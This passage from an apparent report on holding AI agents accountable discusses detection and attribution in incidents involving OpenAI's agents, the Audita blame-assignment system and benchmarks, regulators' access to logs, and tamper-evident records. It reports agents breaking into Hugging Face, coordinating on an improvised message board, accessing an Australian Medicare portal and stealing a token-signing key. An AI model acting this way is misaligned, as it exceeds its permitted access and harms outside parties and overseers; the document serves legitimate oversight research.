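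Detection was therefore the first of the four steps towards accountability to fail, even though the logs had recorded what was needed and staff had seen the message board two weeks before the attack. Reconstruction largely succeeded despite the gaps, as did attribution to a company and its models. METR had no power to impose sanctions, and OpenAI had excluded the adequacy of its safeguards from the questions METR could answer.

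Detection was also slow in the second case. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September. It is unclear from these dates whether OpenAI found the access in its own logs or heard about it from someone outside the company. If OpenAI found it in the logs, the evidence had been there for weeks before anyone noticed. If an outsider reported it, either the logs had missed the access or nobody had searched them properly. Hash-linking the same logs would not have alerted anyone sooner. The retention period could have mattered more, since a log deleted after 30 days would have been gone by the time the company started looking.

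### Which agent was responsible?

Dividing responsibility among the agents was harder than naming the company. While it was active, one agent in the Hugging Face incident issued roughly a tenth of the assignments on the message board, and other agents passed on parts of that work. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this agent.

The Who&When benchmark tests whether a method can use records of a failed task that several agents worked on together to identify the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. Du and Chen reported in August 2026 that the best methods that use a language model as a judge named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. These scores come from the benchmark's original study, and newer models may do better. Other researchers have since trained models specially for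 the task or tested possible causes by replaying the failed run, so the scores are best read as a baseline.

The benchmark's answers are also debatable. According to Du and Chen, in 58.7% of its records an agent assigned to check or coordinate the others stayed silent through the decisive error, and the official answer omits that agent. A method could therefore score perfectly while missing an agent that should have stepped in.

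Audita, Du and Chen's own system, gives each agent a degree of responsibility instead of naming a single culprit. It starts from signed messages that cite the messages they act on, and then works in four steps:

1. It sets aside any message whose intended effect never happened. An instruction that never reached the bank cannot have caused the payment.
2. It finds the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and grades them.
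3. It replays the incident without those messages to check that the harm disappears.
4. It checks whether each agent broke a previously registered duty, since it blames only agents that did.

If an agent should have sent a warning and did not, Audita treats the missing warning as a possible cause.

Either agent's instruction was enough on its own to trigger the €24,000 payment, so each agent scores one half. The scores don't have to add up to 1. If the bank had needed both instructions, each agent would have scored 1, because removing either instruction would have stopped the payment.

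### How well Audita worked

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. The researchers introduced faults and ran three sets of 480 cases. They measured error by adding up the differences between the grades of blame a method gave the agents and the true grades. For example, if two agents each deserve a grade of one half and a method gives both zero, the error is 1.

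| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.589 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over all combinations of agents | 0.223 |
| Audita, when it knows the right answer to the maths problem | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the right answer | 0.159 |

The last row matters most in practice, because an investigator rarely has the correct answers to check against. Audita's lead over the judge is large, but its lead over Shapley values is modest, given how much both methods' results varied between the three sets. On the weakest model tested, Shapley values were more accurate, with an error of 0.041 against Audita's 0.111.

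The design of the comparison also favours Audita. The true grades use the same definition of responsibility that Audita calculates, and they depend on a duty that the researchers gave the aggregator. The aggregator shared responsibility with a solver in 138 of 145 failures, and a judge that has to name one culprit cannot match a shared answer. Du and Chen report that 95–98% of failures were shared across the three sets, but their count for one set, 43 of 47, is 91%.

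For a second test, the researchers built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated incidents based on patterns in 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita's error was zero on all five main types. The researchers derived the correct answers from the same causal rules that Audita uses, so this result mostly confirms that the program computes its own definition correctly.

In 300 CulpaBench accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita blamed no one, while language-model judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 incidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because an agent had failed to order a stop. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed that agent as a candidate. A court or insurer that gave a log to a chatbot and asked who was to blame might therefore get a confident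 accusation after an accident that was nobody's fault.

Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions, all of which would have been doubtful at OpenAI in July:

| Assumption | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Investigators can replay the incident exactly | OpenAI locked away the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and METR could not query it |
| Agents influence one another only through the recorded channel | Agents used an improvised message board and sometimes exchanged files through outside services |
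| Nobody steals a signing key | Agents obtained a key that one of OpenAI's servers used to sign administrators' access tokens |

The theft of the key shows that agents may be able to reach keys stored on machines they break into, although this key did not protect a log. Even the statistical fallback for inexact replays requires access to the model. An operator may have good safety reasons to shut down a dangerous model after an incident, but it should keep a sealed copy that investigators can run under supervision.

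### Who can demand the records

METR saw OpenAI's records because OpenAI invited it. OpenAI set the dates, agreed to seven questions and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. METR took no payment apart from the free credits. It stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted it worried that the investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It said this worry had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions.

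In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, one reader argued against calling such an investigation independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its data proved insufficient. OpenAI's cooperation probably helped METR learn more, but a hostile company could have refused access altogether.

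Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act let the European Commission, without being invited, demand information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026 it can also fine providers that refuse. But the Act's definition of these models excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI describes the model behind most of the attack as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, so these powers may well not cover it. They are more likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market.

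Article 21 lets national authorities require the provider of a high-risk system to hand over the automatically generated logs under its control. Like the Act's recording duties, it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Illinois SB 315 provides for auditors of AI developers. An auditor with a legal mandate would still need a way to tell whether the developer had handed over everything, even though it would not depend on goodwill as METR did. Auditors could start with METR's method of drawing entries from one record and looking for them in another, preferably one the developer does not hold.

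Companies have promised other forms of access but not yet provided them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks either promise may hurt its reputation, but outsiders gain no right to see its logs.

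By taking away a signed head of the company's logs every evening, embedded evaluators could still solve a problem that METR could not. They would not need to read the logs, so the company could keep its research secret. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Daily heads would give those researchers a firmer basis for trusting the transcripts than a company's assurance that they are unedited.

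### No direct comparison

No published study appears to compare how tamper-evident and ordinary agent logs affect operators or the people their agents harm. Existing tests measure technical results, such as how often different kinds of log revealed tampering in the Agent Flight Recorder's tests.

In the closest comparison, Du and Chen applied the same forgeries and deletions to a signed record and to an unsigned copy with identical text. In the signed record, every forged message failed verification, so Audita ignored the forgeries and reached the same verdict as before. This is good evidence that signatures protect an automated verdict from forged messages. It doesn't show whether victims recover more money, operators settle disputes faster or anyone runs agents more carefully.

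Industry guidance has moved ahead of this evidence. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reporting the conclusions of an international meeting in Singapore, list auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents. They acknowledge that the evidence is much more mature for some principles than for others. They also argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

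An insurer could run the missing comparison by giving a random half of its customers a signed copy of each decision its agent makes about them and leaving the rest to request the ordinary log if they complain. After a year or two, it could compare how many people in each group challenged a decision, how many succeeded and how long the disputes took. It would need a third group that received unsigned copies to separate the effect of the signature from the effect of having a copy.
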